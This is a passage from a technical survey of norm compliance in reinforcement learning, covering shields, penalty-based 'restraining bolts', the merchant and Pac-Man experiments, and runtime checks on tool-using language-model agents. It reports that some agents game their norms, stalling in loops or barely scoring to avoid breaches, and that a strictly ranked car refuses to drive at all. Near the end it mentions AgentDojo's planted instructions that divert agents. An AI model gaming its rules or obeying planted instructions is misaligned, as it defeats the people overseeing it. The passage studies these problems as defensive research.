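An example in Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, shows what the lenient formula loses. A cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence of any colour. The lenient formula for these rules is G(fence → (white ∨ sea)), in which either "white" or "sea" makes a fence acceptable. But a fence by the sea is allowed, while a white fence inland is still a breach, though a less serious one. Hatschka and colleagues warn that treating a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception partly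 loses the original obligation.

### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the same point in the merchant game, using the norms about danger from Neufeld's later experiment. A pacifist merchant must keep out of dangerous areas or, failing that, negotiate by handing over its goods. On their map, the merchant must cross one dangerous area to get from its home to the market, but it can go round a second. The merchant is meant to cross the first area, hand over its goods there, and then avoid the second.

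| Constraint | Best path to the market |
|---|---|
| Full compliance formula | None, because the merchant cannot leave its home area |
| Weak compliance formula | Crosses both dangerous areas, handing over its goods |
| Normative supervisor | Crosses the unavoidable area, hands over its goods, goes round the other |

For full compliance, the algorithms marked four combinations of labels as bad: the merchant in danger with wood, with ore, with both and with neither. Together these prohibitions amount to G¬danger, which leaves out the duty to negotiate, as Proposition 1 predicts.

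For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the ban on dangerous areas, as Proposition 2 allows, and ran the algorithms again. The result was equivalent to

G(danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)),

where "empty" means that the merchant is carrying nothing. Nothing in this formula discourages the merchant from entering a dangerous area, so the most rewarding path leads through both. The formula also has an oddity like that of the red-light rule, since a merchant that enters with nothing to hand over breaks it.

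The supervisor produces the intended path because the ban remains among its rules after the first breach. When the merchant reaches the second area and has a safe way round, the supervisor removes the actions that lead into danger. This success depends partly on the map, however, because the supervisor looks only one step ahead. If the way round the second area had led to two more dangerous areas that the merchant could not avoid, the supervisor would still have sent it that way.

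The comparison with the formulas is also indirect. Neufeld and colleagues did not run a shield, because the tool they had in mind was still under development. Instead, they picked by hand the best paths that the formulas allow, while the supervisor controlled a trained agent. They used a single small map with no randomness. The experiment can't show how often real norms have this structure, or whether a shielded agent would learn those paths. The two propositions don't depend on the game and hold for any norms that meet their assumptions.

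### Is temporal logic to blame?

The proofs of the two propositions use no temporal operator. The same problem arises in ordinary logic, where "the vase does not move, and if it moves, it moves gently" is equivalent to "the vase does not move". Any method that reduces the two norms to a single set of acceptable traces will lose one of them, whatever language the designer uses to describe the set. Neufeld similarly attributes the problem to the fact that one formula can only sort paths into compliant and non-compliant.

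The obvious remedy is to rank two formulas, so that the agent aims for full compliance and falls back on weak compliance when it has to. Neufeld and colleagues suggested something similar as future work. Researchers who use temporal logic to plan robots' movements had already faced the related problem of sets of rules that a robot cannot fully obey. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives a method for finding a trace that satisfies as many high-priority formulas as possible.

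Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, give designers a language for writing down the ranking. The language extends LTL on finite traces with an operator that means "A if possible, and otherwise at least B". Each trace gets a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and an algorithm finds the policy with the lowest expected score.

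Applied to the pacifist merchant, the specification could be "reach the market, and never be in danger if possible, and otherwise at least hand over the goods". Li and colleagues' definitions then give these scores:

- **1/3** for reaching the market without entering a dangerous area
- **2/3** for reaching it and handing over the goods in every dangerous area on the way
- **1** for everything else, including staying at home

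No route on this map scores 1/3, so the best available score is 2/3, and the merchant sets out. Ranking the formulas therefore avoids the paralysis that the strict formula causes. But crossing one dangerous area and crossing both score the same 2/3. Entering the first area makes "never in danger" false of the whole trace, so the ranking gives the merchant no reason to avoid the second. If reward breaks ties, the merchant will cross both areas, just as it did under the lenient formula alone.

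The same limit appears in a hospital example from *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022). A robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, but waiting for them delays the delivery. It can also sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its rules are LTL formulas ranked by priority. "Never do anything dangerous" comes first, then "never annoy anyone", then the goals of arriving and arriving without delay. The robot therefore asks politely. For an urgent delivery, the designer can move the goals above the rule against annoyance, so that the robot sounds the horn, but still never near the theatre.

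This is sensible behaviour, and it comes entirely from ranked temporal formulas. But after one blast of the horn, "never annoy anyone" is permanently false, so this rule no longer counts against a second blast. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less able to express values that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees.

A designer can repair the merchant's ranking by inserting a formula between its two formulas. If "enter" is true whenever the merchant enters a dangerous area, then ¬F(enter ∧ X F enter) means it does so at most once. The ranking becomes "never in danger, otherwise in danger at most once and hand over the goods, otherwise hand over the goods every time". On Li and colleagues' scale, crossing one area now scores 1/2 and crossing both scores 3/4, so the merchant takes the intended path. Temporal logic can therefore describe everything this map requires, but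 a map with ten dangerous areas might need ten such formulas, and no finite list can distinguish every possible number of breaches.

Another repair is to re-evaluate the formulas after each breach. Once the merchant has left the first area, "never in danger from now on" can be true again. An agent that then replans with the same two formulas will avoid the second area. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a related step to check secondary duties. For example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, it ought to place an order next. To test whether an agent has such a secondary duty, the researchers check for it starting from the situations in which the agent has violated the primary duty.

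Starting over helps only after the breach. If the merchant must choose at the start between a route with one unavoidable dangerous area and a route with two, both still score 2/3.

Counting breaches solves this, but it gives each trace a number instead of a verdict of true or false. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) assigns each trace a "level of unsafety" for each rule, which measures how much of the trace is at fault, and compares traces on the most important rules first. Each rule is still an automaton of the kind a shield uses. Claßen and Delgrande also derive a number, starting from deontic rules. In their version of the gentle murder, an action that is not a murder has rank 0, a gentle murder has rank 1 and any other murder has rank 2. They add up the ranks over a course of action and convert the total into a quantity that an ordinary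 planner can minimise without further deontic reasoning.

Under this scheme, a second murder counts as a further wrong, as it should. But adding up ranks also commits the designer to treating some number of minor breaches as equivalent to a serious one. If the same ranks applied to the household robot's vase, with 1 for a gentle move and 2 for a rough one, three gentle moves would score 3 and one rough move would score 2, so the robot would prefer the rough move.

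## Penalties, priorities and recovery after a violation

When no safe action remains, a shield's guarantee no longer applies. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no strategy can ensure a specification holds from a position outside the winning region.

A system outside the region may still avoid a breach. On an icy road, a car that has braked too late to be sure of stopping in time may still do so if it doesn't slide. But a standard shield only checks whether an action is sure to keep the car inside the region, so it cannot identify the action most likely to avoid a breach. After a breach, it treats every continuation as equally bad.

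### Shields that recover

Researchers have built shields that "recover", but by this they usually don't mean repairing a violation. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The lights' controller may be too complex to verify, so a shield checks each output and immediately replaces any that would break these rules.

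Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can switch both to red or leave only the farm road green. Which of these the controller should have chosen affects what it may do next, but the shield cannot determine this, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. A *k-stabilising* shield never lets the lights break a rule, and after such an error it may depart from the controller's outputs for at most k steps in a row, a period called the "recovery". If the controller makes a second error during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its outputs close to the controller's.

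For some systems, no shield can guarantee recovery within k steps, however large k is. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that must leave any restricted zone within two steps. An operator orders it to keep watching a place inside a zone, and the shield sends it out. The planning software continues to issue waypoints as if the drone were still inside. The drone can't reach some of them from its real position, so the shield has to correct the route again, possibly for ever. An *admissible* shield recovers within a fixed number of steps if any shield could guarantee that. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the planner's next commands happen to help. It can also handle further errors during recovery.

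The drone's rule resembles the delivery robot's duty to leave a garden it has wrongly entered. A shield can enforce such a duty only if the specification treats the entry as allowed. If the entry counts as a violation, the automaton reaches its failure state before the duty begins.

A newer kind of shield learns how to get out of danger. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a breach. Before each action, the shield estimates how likely a breach would be if the agent took the action and the backup policy then took over permanently. If that probability is below the step's threshold, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy acts.

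The thresholds for all the steps add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. This is meant to keep small risks from adding up to more than ε, as they can when each step has its own fixed limit. With a total of 5 per cent and 100 steps, for example, the designer could allow 0.05 per cent at each step.

Under Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the agent keeps the rule with probability at least 1 − ε if the backup policy alone would keep the risk below ε from every starting situation. This condition seems too weak, because the backup policy's own risk is added to the risk that the thresholds allow. If the agent has to begin with a backup action that carries a 4 per cent risk, and its later actions use up a 5 per cent budget, the total risk is nearly 9 per cent. The problem disappears if the backup policy carries no risk at the start, or if its risk also counts against the budget.

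*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also places recovery before the breach. It distinguishes recoverable situations, from which the backup policy can return to safety, from irrecoverable ones, in which the system breaks the rule anyway. Stopping is not always a good last resort. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. Such a robot may need to put the object down safely or hand over to a human, and it should resume only after the problem has been resolved and its authority renewed. These duties apply when normal operation has failed, and a specification of forbidden traces doesn't include them unless somebody adds them.

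### A penalty for each norm

Penalties are another way to guide an agent after a breach. The method comes from the *restraining bolt*. The original 2019 version gave an agent extra reward whenever its trace so far satisfied a given formula of LTL on finite traces.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reversed this. Its *normative restraining bolt* is a set of *violation specifications*, temporal-logic formulas that each become true when the agent breaks a particular norm. Each specification has a penalty that is subtracted from the agent's reward. The idea follows Anderson's reduction of obligation, with the numerical penalty as the sanction.

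| Norm | Example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory when q | Lamp on when it is dark | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| After q, achieve p before deadline d | After a trespass, report it before the shift ends | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |
| After q, keep p true until d | After collecting a parcel, keep it dry until delivery | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |

The designer can allow an exception by adding a second formula that cancels the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot loses 100 points for satisfying F garden. The designer can attach a reward of 100 to F(garden ∧ invited), so that an invited visit carries no net penalty. This keeps the ban and the permission in separate formulas, whereas G(garden → invited) combines them.

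A program translates each formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes, so the agent can learn to act differently when a report is outstanding. The formulas can also refer to actions, so a ban on felling trees no longer needs the indirect description that caused problems in the 2022 Merchant experiments.

The automaton must also handle repeated breaches. Once an "eventually" formula becomes true, it stays true, so the agent would receive the penalty at every later step whatever it did. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach. For the first two kinds of norm in the table, it returns to its starting state. The third kind of duty is still in force after a breach, so the automaton returns to the state it was in just before, and a robot that leaves a parcel in the rain for five steps receives five penalties.

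The reset solves the problem that ranked formulas had with a second breach. Neufeld and colleagues gave the pacifist merchant a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. The merchant crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid, handed over its goods and went round the second dangerous area. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid that one.

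### Why rewarding compliance made agents stall

Rewarding compliance works less well than penalising violations because the agent can earn more reward by making the episode last longer. The compliance formula G(q → p) is true for as long as q has not happened, so the agent earns the reward at every step on which it breaks no rule. In their experiments with the original method, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason.

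They illustrate the problem with a small map. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. It must not cut down trees, and it earns r points for each step in which it obeys this rule. The discount factor is 0.9.

Felling the tree brings 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, which together are worth 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. The reward r must be larger than this to make compliance worthwhile. However, the merchant can stay in a dangerous area and make 15 futile attempts to escape, collecting r each time. Going to the market is better only if r is below about 60, so no value of r meets both requirements.

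The calculation assumes that the merchant loses the reward for only one step when it fells the tree. Under the original method, G(q → p) would remain false after a breach, so the merchant would lose the reward for the rest of the journey. Any r between about 22 and 60 would then work on this map, but after felling one tree the merchant would have no reason to spare any others.

With a penalty for felling, any amount above 103.1 is enough, since waiting earns nothing.

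### What a penalty can buy

Suppose the delivery robot loses 100 points for entering a garden uninvited and another 20 if it does not then leave and report the entry. It loses 5 points for the time spent leaving and reporting. The table shows the robot's total in three situations, compared with keeping to the pavement.

| Situation | Keep out | Enter, leave and report | Enter and do not report |
|---|---|---|---|
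| The short cut gains 30 | 0 | −75 | −90 |
| A cyclist knocks the robot into the garden | Impossible | −105 | −120 |
| The short cut gains 150 | 0 | 45 | 30 |

The robot stays out of the garden if entering would gain it 30. If it ends up there anyway, it still reports the entry, because the second penalty applies whether or not the first was avoidable. If entering would gain it 150, the robot enters deliberately and then reports the entry.

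Each penalty has to outweigh the temptation to break its norm, but need not reflect how serious the breach is. If leaving and reporting lost the robot 25 points, it would skip the report, however large the first penalty. Similarly, the pacifist merchant's primary duty was to keep out of danger, but making it give up valuable goods required the larger penalty.

### Is a priced rule still a rule?

A parking fine means that the driver did something wrong, even if a parking fee would have been the same amount. A learning algorithm receives only the amount. One objection to penalties is therefore that they act as fees rather than prohibitions, so the agent breaks a rule whenever the reward it gains exceeds the penalty.

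Part of the distinction remains outside the agent's calculation. The violation specification still marks the entry as a breach, the ban still applies the next time, and incurring the penalty does not cancel the duty to report. An operator who reads the record can withdraw a robot that keeps incurring it. But the distinction does not affect the agent's choice unless the operator's response also affects the agent's reward.

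Whether the robot should break the ban to gain 150 points depends on what the points stand for. Most people would want it to enter to reach an injured child, but the ban was meant to keep it from weighing entry against extra deliveries. The designer has to make this distinction when setting the reward, because the robot receives the same 150 points in both cases.

A penalty set above every possible gain would prevent deliberate breaches, at least until something like the roadworks raised the gain, but it would not rule out risky behaviour. Suppose a short cut along an unfenced lawn gains 30 points and has a one in four chance of taking the robot into the garden. The expected cost is a quarter of 105, or 26.25 points, so the robot takes the short cut. Goodall and Belardinelli make the same objection to methods that limit the expected cost of violations, because such limits do not guarantee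 that unsafe events never happen.

### Norms that conflict

When an agent cannot obey all its norms, the penalties determine which one it breaks. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. It had four norms written in LTL, each with a weight:

- keep the rooms clean (1)
- do not interrupt people who are talking (5)
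- do not get damaged (200)
- do not let people get injured (40,000).

At each step, the robot could suspend a norm by paying its weight, which left that norm's automaton where it was.

In one test, the robot cleaned up broken glass on the floor, even though doing so damaged it and carried a penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for even one step would have carried an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, because a person had a one in eight chance of walking in.

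In another test, the robot could warn the person, who was likely to be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting was about 4 points. Leaving the glass on the floor forever added 1 point per step, which came to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The total of 104 was less than the 200 for cleaning up, so the robot gave the warning and never cleaned up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995, the permanent mess would have added 200 points, for a total of about 204, and cleaning up would have been the better choice. The robot's decision therefore depends on how much less a future wrong counts than a present one. Kasenberg and Scheutz call such discounting debatable. Their method also needs a complete model of the environment, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of norms.

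### Computing penalties from an order of priority

Designers often know which norms matter more but not how large the penalty for violating each should be. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced *ordered normative restraining bolts*, for which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective, and the agent learns to estimate future violations of each one, as well as future reward.

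Suppose the delivery robot must above all finish before sunset and, as a second priority, keep out of gardens. It has three possible routes:

| Route | Late finishes | Trespasses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Route A ranks first because A and B both finish on time and A involves fewer trespasses. The algorithm then looks for the smallest penalties that make A the best choice. Let *late* and *trespass* stand for the two penalties. A beats B if 20 − *trespass* is greater than 50 − 2 × *trespass*, so *trespass* must exceed 30. A beats C if 20 − *trespass* is greater than 10 − *late*, so *late* must exceed *trespass* − 10. The smallest penalties are therefore just above 30 for a trespass and just above 20 for finishing late, even though finishing on time is the more important norm.

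The same happened in the merchant game, where the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The computed penalties were 15.5 and 57.5. The merchant circled near its home until time ran out when it had only the norm against dangerous areas, but with both norms it crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid and went round the other. For the pacifist merchant, the algorithm found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, about half those the researchers had chosen by trial and error.

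Neufeld and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first concerns a *maximally compliant* policy, which minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. Such a policy exists if, in every situation, at least one action is best for all the norms. This condition excludes dilemmas in which obeying one norm means breaking another. The second guarantee covers these dilemmas too. A policy that follows the ranking always exists, and any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties follows the ranking.

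Discounting weakens the first guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, which is less than one violation now. A policy can therefore minimise the discounted number of violations by postponing them, even if it commits more in total.

Separate estimates also let the designer switch a norm on or off by changing its weight, without retraining the agent. In one test, the merchant was forbidden to fell trees, but a permission to fell one came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree standing, felled the second and left the rest. The permission cancelled the penalty for felling by adding the same number of points, 88.1. If the designer switched off the ban but left the permission on, however, the merchant would earn a bonus for felling.

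Computing the penalties takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to find every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties, and the number of such policies can grow exponentially with the number of situations. For the sunset example, with two norms on a small map, this took about two and a half hours on one processor core of a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The algorithm is also a form of value iteration, which normally needs a full model of the environment, although the agent's later training does not.

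Strict priority can also keep an agent from acting at all. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because every journey carries some risk of a collision and staying put carries none. Making the journey safer does not help unless the risk falls to zero. The car will drive only if the designer lets the value of a journey outweigh a small enough risk, which reintroduces the trade-off that a strict ranking was meant to avoid.

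### Norms in a larger Pac-Man game

The same study, published in 2026, applied normative restraining bolts to agents that use neural networks. The game was *Pac-Man* in a maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each one eaten then earns 200 points. The researchers combined four norms into six sets:

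- **Vegan:** do not eat ghosts.
- **Blue permission:** the blue ghost is an exception. With the vegan norm, this makes the "vegetarian" set.
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- **Forfeit:** after eating a ghost, give up a turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

They trained the agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Training took between 2.5 and 20 million steps. Most agents received 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, together with the states of the norm automata.

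The researchers could not feasibly compute exact penalties for this maze, so they searched for good ones. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and scored the resulting agents on reward and compliance. They weighted each rank of norm ten times as heavily as the rank below, so a small rise in violations of an important norm could be acceptable if it greatly reduced violations of a lesser one. They then trained 20 agents with the chosen penalties and tested each for 10,000 games.

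| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game without norm training | Violations per game with it | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 3.71 | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 3.64 | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 1.85 | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 1.82 | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.65 | 0.121 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.73 | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |

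Without norms, the agents won about 85 per cent of games and scored about 1,490. The vegan agents lost many points by leaving the ghosts alone, but they won slightly more games. The vegetarian agent trained with PPO ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without norms. The researchers think it had trouble telling the ghosts apart, so it avoided many that it was allowed to eat.

The harder tests combined the hungry and vegan norms, with the hungry norm taking priority. An agent that scores 100 points has to break one of them. Ideally it eats one ghost early in the game and none after that.

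| Norms | Algorithm | Games in which it ate no ghost in time | Ghosts eaten per game | Forfeits missed per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | – | 18% |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| Hungry, vegan and forfeit | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 0 | 77% |
| Hungry, vegan and forfeit | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

The penalised PPO agents came close to the ideal, breaking the lesser norm when they had to and then almost always giving up a turn as required. With the forfeit norm added, they ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to give up a turn only about three times in 1,000 games. The agents trained without norms missed more than three forfeits per game.

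DQN won only 18 per cent of its games with the hungry and vegan norms. In about half of the games, its agents neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry norm. The hungry norm's deadline depended on the score, so this was possible only if the game ended before they had scored 100 points. Agents could therefore satisfy both norms by hardly scoring. The researchers had chosen the penalties using PPO, which may explain part of the failure, but DQN had also done much worse on these norms in preliminary tests.

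The search does not always find the best penalties either. For the set that combined the hungry norm with the vegetarian ones, different penalties cut DQN's violations per game from 0.173 to 0.078 for the hungry norm and from 0.206 to 0.052 for the vegetarian norm. The average score fell by only about 40 points.

Some agents learned from images of the game instead of features. They violated the vegan norm only 0.0009 times per game, but the vegetarian norms 0.10 times, because edible ghosts turn very pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. With the hungry norm they won only 65 per cent of games on average, though the best trial won 86 per cent. For the remaining sets, including the one with the forfeit, training failed to produce agents that played well. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity, and the agents found it hard to connect the two when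 the vegan norm penalised eating. The game gave even these agents correct labels, whereas a robot that had to recognise a garden from a camera image would make mistakes, and would sometimes be penalised wrongly or escape a penalty it deserved.

Neufeld and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for two other methods. *Policy fixes* uses a logic-based planner to find the smallest changes that make an agent's decisions comply. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* builds such fixes into the training of a neural network.

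| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

Restraining bolts were clearly better on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norms, restraining bolts with PPO had slightly fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL but a lower score, while those with DQN had a higher score but more violations. Restraining bolts also used more training steps, but they need no model of the game, while both other methods require an abstract one. The other methods are also limited to norms that require an agent to keep something true, so the comparison leaves out the conflict and the forfeit.

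### The violations that remain

A rate of 0.005 violations per game means about 50 violations in 10,000 games. That is tolerable when the violation is eating a ghost, but not when it is hitting a pedestrian. A shield guarantees no violations, even during training, as long as its model and labels are correct.

A shield could guarantee that Pac-Man obeys both the hungry and the vegan norm, but Pac-Man could then never win. The two norms conflict, and the only traces that satisfy both are those on which it never scores 100 points. The shield would therefore let it eat a few pellets and then block the one that would take it to 100. An agent trained with penalties breaks the vegan norm once, gives up a turn and usually goes on to win the game.

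Penalties teach recovery only if the agent gets enough practice at it. In the forfeit test, the conflict forced a breach in almost every complete game, so the agent had many chances to learn the secondary duty. A delivery robot that hardly ever enters a garden will rarely learn from experience what to do there, and one that trains behind a perfect shield never will. To provide that practice, the designer could start some training episodes with the robot already in the wrong garden.

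## Open-ended environments and agents that use tools

The merchant's forest and the *Pac-Man* maze are closed worlds. The researchers knew every kind of situation that could arise in them, and the games supplied correct labels. Suppose the delivery robot's operator instead sends it to a town that nobody has surveyed. Three things may now be missing:

- **A model of what actions lead to.** Nobody has measured how far the robot slides on wet cobbles.
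- **Reliable labels.** The camera system has never seen a lawn that runs into a public verge without a fence.
- **A complete set of rules.** The operator has banned private gardens but never thought about allotments.

The two views differ mainly over the model, which a shield needs and the normative supervisor does not. But deontic approaches need labels just as much as shields do. "If you are in a garden uninvited, leave" gives the robot an actual duty only when something establishes that it is in a garden uninvited. Logicians call deriving the duty from the norm and that fact *factual detachment*. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) describes it as a weak point of some deontic logics, and proposes norms whose conditions can refer to an agent's beliefs. With such norms, a robot that mistakes a lawn for a verge would derive the duties that apply on a verge.

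Both approaches also need somebody to anticipate the case and provide a rule that covers it. If the operator adds that an allotment counts as a private garden, a theorem prover infers that the ban, the exception for invitations and the duty to leave all apply to allotments. Widening the label "garden" to include allotments has the same effect on formulas, as long as they all use that label.

### Shields that learn their own model

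In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) built shields for environments that nobody had modelled. Their method records the agent's actions and what followed, then condenses these records into a small state machine by merging histories that seem to lead to equivalent situations. It computes a shield from this machine in the usual way and repeats the process as training continues.

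Merging histories lets the shield generalise. If the robot has hit a wall in one place, the shield may stop it from hitting a wall in a similar place. Merging too readily would block harmless actions, so the algorithm merges two histories only if they share a long enough continuation.

The shield treats an action as safe if the agent has never tried it, because otherwise the agent could not explore. This weakens the guarantee. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every breach once the learned machine covers everything the real system can do. They expect the machine to reach that coverage only "in the limit", and only if the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows and its training episodes are long enough. Before then, the shield mostly stops the agent from repeating its mistakes.

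In all seven test problems, this shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing game, it reduced such episodes by about 77 per cent. But in a small grid where a second robot moved at random, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the trained robot was less safe than one trained without a shield.

More recent methods make stronger assumptions and can give stronger guarantees. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows all the possible situations and which situations can follow which, so the agent has to learn only the transition probabilities. Heck and colleagues note that a shield based on a learned model can provide provable safety if the model is guaranteed to be accurate.

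*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee. The method starts with data from an earlier system or a simulator. For each uncertain probability, it computes a range that very likely contains the true value, and the shield guards against the worst case within these ranges. The guarantee has two layers. For example, it can give 99 per cent confidence that the robot will obey the safety formula with a probability of at least 95 per cent. More data narrows the ranges, which lets the shield allow more actions.

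Their shield also avoids the problem in the coin example that Heck and colleagues used to show the limits of probabilistic shields. It requires the agent to divide its risk allowance before the coin lands. If the total allowance is 50 per cent, an agent that reserves enough to take the fatal action on the left has none remaining for the right.

These methods learn what actions lead to, but still take the labels as given. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study the reverse case, in which the designer knows how the system moves but its sensors sometimes misclassify what they detect. They estimate ranges for the error rates from labelled examples, and the shield accounts for every situation the system might be in. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates fall within the estimated ranges, which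 they may not if the examples came from lawns in a different town.

### What a record of tool calls contains

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, for example to search a database, send an email or make a payment. Nobody can model everything that an email or a web page might contain, but many rules for such agents concern only the calls, such as "get approval before deleting anything". To enforce these rules, a shield needs to track which calls the agent has made and a few facts about the results, so the labels and the rules matter more than having a full model.

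Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, show what happens when labels are missing. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and time limits. Each rule required approval, consent or confirmation before a certain kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. They then checked recorded runs from AgentDojo against these rules. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its task.

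The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the runs in which an attack had succeeded, but also 29.3 per cent of the runs without an attack. For banking tasks, the figures were 97.4 and 79.2 per cent. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" in effect prohibited all payments. The same problem would have arisen with a deontic theorem prover, since it would have worked from the same recordings.

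### From a manual to a shield

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, present a shield for agents that have to follow a written manual. Their running example is a company's travel policy:

1. Check the distance before making any booking.
2. Do not fly if the distance is under 500 kilometres.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

MENTOR turns the manual into a shield and applies it in five steps:

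1. **Translate the manual into LTL.** One language model writes the formulas. A second invents test traces and decides from the manual whether each complies. A program compares the two sets of verdicts, and the models revise their work until they agree or run out of attempts, with a third model settling disputes. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right but does not prove it.
2. **Translate the limits on arguments.** A call has arguments, such as the route and the class of travel. These can be any text or number, which plain LTL labels cannot cover. The third rule therefore becomes a constraint that a solver checks separately.
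3. **Build a game.** As with an ordinary shield, an algorithm uses a game between the agent and its environment to find the *unsafe* calls, which break a rule or make a later breach unavoidable. It also marks a call as *progressing* if it helps to fulfil an *open duty*, an obligation that has arisen but that the agent has not yet met.
4. **Supply the labels.** While the agent works, another language model reads the request and any results in ordinary language, and converts them into labels from a fixed list.
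5. **Block and advise.** The shield blocks unsafe calls and calls with forbidden arguments. It tells the agent which rule applies and suggests a call that would comply. It also reminds the agent of open duties.

The first two rules become

- ¬booked W checked
- G(short → G ¬flight)

The operator W, "weak until", forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance, so an agent that never checks can never book. A trip request adds F confirmed, which requires a booking to eventually succeed. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago does not allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

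Suppose a traveller asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent first tries to book a train, and the shield prompts it to check the distance. The distance is 700 kilometres, so flying is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class, and the shield blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy. Once the airline has confirmed the booking, the agent can finish.

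The agent could not have finished earlier, because MENTOR treats "done" as a call and blocks it until every duty is fulfilled. This gives "eventually" a deadline, which it would lack on an endless trace, so MENTOR can enforce duties as well as prohibitions without an operator for obligation. If the manual waives a duty q under a condition r, the formula becomes F(q ∨ r). In one benchmark, though, the shield stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls, so an agent could still finish with a duty unfulfilled.

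### How well MENTOR works

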